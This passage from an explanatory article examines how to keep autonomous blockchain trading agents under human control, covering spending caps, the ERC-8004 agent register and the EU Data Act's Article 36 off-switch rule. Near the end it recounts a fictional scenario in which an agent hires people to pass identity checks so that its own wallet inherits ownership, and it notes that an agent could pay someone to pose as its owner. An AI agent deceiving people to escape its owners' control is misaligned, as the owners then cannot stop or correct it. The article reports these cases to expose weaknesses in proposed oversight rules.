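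The weekly cap works well here because the plan never holds money for more than one purchase. But the unspent $3,000 remains in the wallet, so the owner still needs a way to withdraw it without the agent's key. The cap would fail if the plan drew on an unlimited token approval that the wallet didn't count toward it.

### What a register of agents can do

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for registering agents. Hu and Fangting describe it as having three registries: one for an agent's identity, one for its reputation and one for validating its work. Each agent gets an identifier that other people and programs can look up. Marino and Juels say the standard is meant to build trust so that agents will transact on Ethereum.

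Such a register can help an investigator identify who is behind an agent, but changing an entry doesn't revoke the agent's permissions. A token contract checks its own list of approvals, and a purchase plan checks its own rules. Neither checks the register, so an agent with a terrible reputation can still use its wallet and its old approvals.

A developer could write a wallet or contract that checks the register before every action and blocks the action if the agent is marked as stopped. The register would then be a shared off switch for every contract built this way. It would also be a single point of failure, since anyone who gained control of the entry could stop or restart all of them.

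### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act already requires an off switch for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. According to DATUREX's *Art. 36 Data Act*, which reproduces the text, the article binds the vendor of an application that uses smart contracts or, if there is none, anyone whose business involves deploying them for others to carry out such agreements. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists the article's requirements, including access controls, a safe way to terminate or interrupt the contract, and archives of its code and transaction data.

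A trading agent's purchase plan falls outside this because it doesn't carry out a data-sharing agreement. A company that sold software that lets agents trade access to data through smart contracts might well be covered.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would remove even this narrow rule by deleting Article 36. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons: there were no harmonised standards, terms such as "robustness" were not clearly defined, and a termination mechanism was "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains built on immutable ledgers.

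The complaint about vague terms is reasonable, since a developer can't easily prove that a contract meets an undefined standard. The argument about immutability is much weaker. Marino and Juels showed in 2016 that a one-way switch can end a contract's activity without altering the ledger's history or the contract's code. A termination rule would conflict only with contracts whose developers deliberately left out such a control.

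The committee's draft opinion from June 2026 opposes the deletion. It accepts that the legal uncertainty needs fixing but warns that removing the article would leave a gap in the rules for automated data sharing.

The deletion had not become law by early November 2026. The EU adopted the AI part of the wider package on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. That may have led some people to think the Data Act had changed too. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October the member states agreed only a negotiating position on the Data Act part. Talks were to begin once Parliament had settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 36 applies until the EU adopts a change.

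An operator outside its scope can still adopt parts of it. The archive would be particularly useful in a shutdown, because it would preserve the code and records needed to build the inventory.

### A human owner on paper

Another possible rule is that every agent must have a human owner. Hu and Fangting explore how this rule might fail by inventing an Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035. The standard requires each agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir, who can claim the agent when the owner dies. If no heir claims it, a community votes on a new owner.

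The standard needs a reliable way to verify a death and to confirm that the owner and heir are human. Hu and Fangting tested the standard by imagining attacks and adding defences. In one attack, criminals take over a living owner's agents by bribing the people who certify deaths. Requiring more witnesses and a waiting period makes this harder, but gives more power to institutions that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

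In the final attack, the agent obeys every rule. It hires people to pass the identity checks, so the register shows a verified human owner and a verified heir, but the heir's wallet belongs to the agent. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, and no human controls the agent even though its paperwork is complete.

This is fiction, and it isn't evidence of how likely such a fraud is. But the flaw is real, because a name can pass a register's check even if the named person can't stop the agent. Hu and Fangting also acknowledge that nobody can force an agent on an open blockchain to follow the standard.

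A rule could instead require owners to demonstrate control, for instance by pausing the agent in a test and cancelling one of its scheduled actions. Renewing a permission partly demonstrates control, and it also avoids the need to prove a death, because the permission lapses within the week if the owner dies and nobody else renews it. An agent could get around this too, by paying somebody to pose as its owner and send the renewals.
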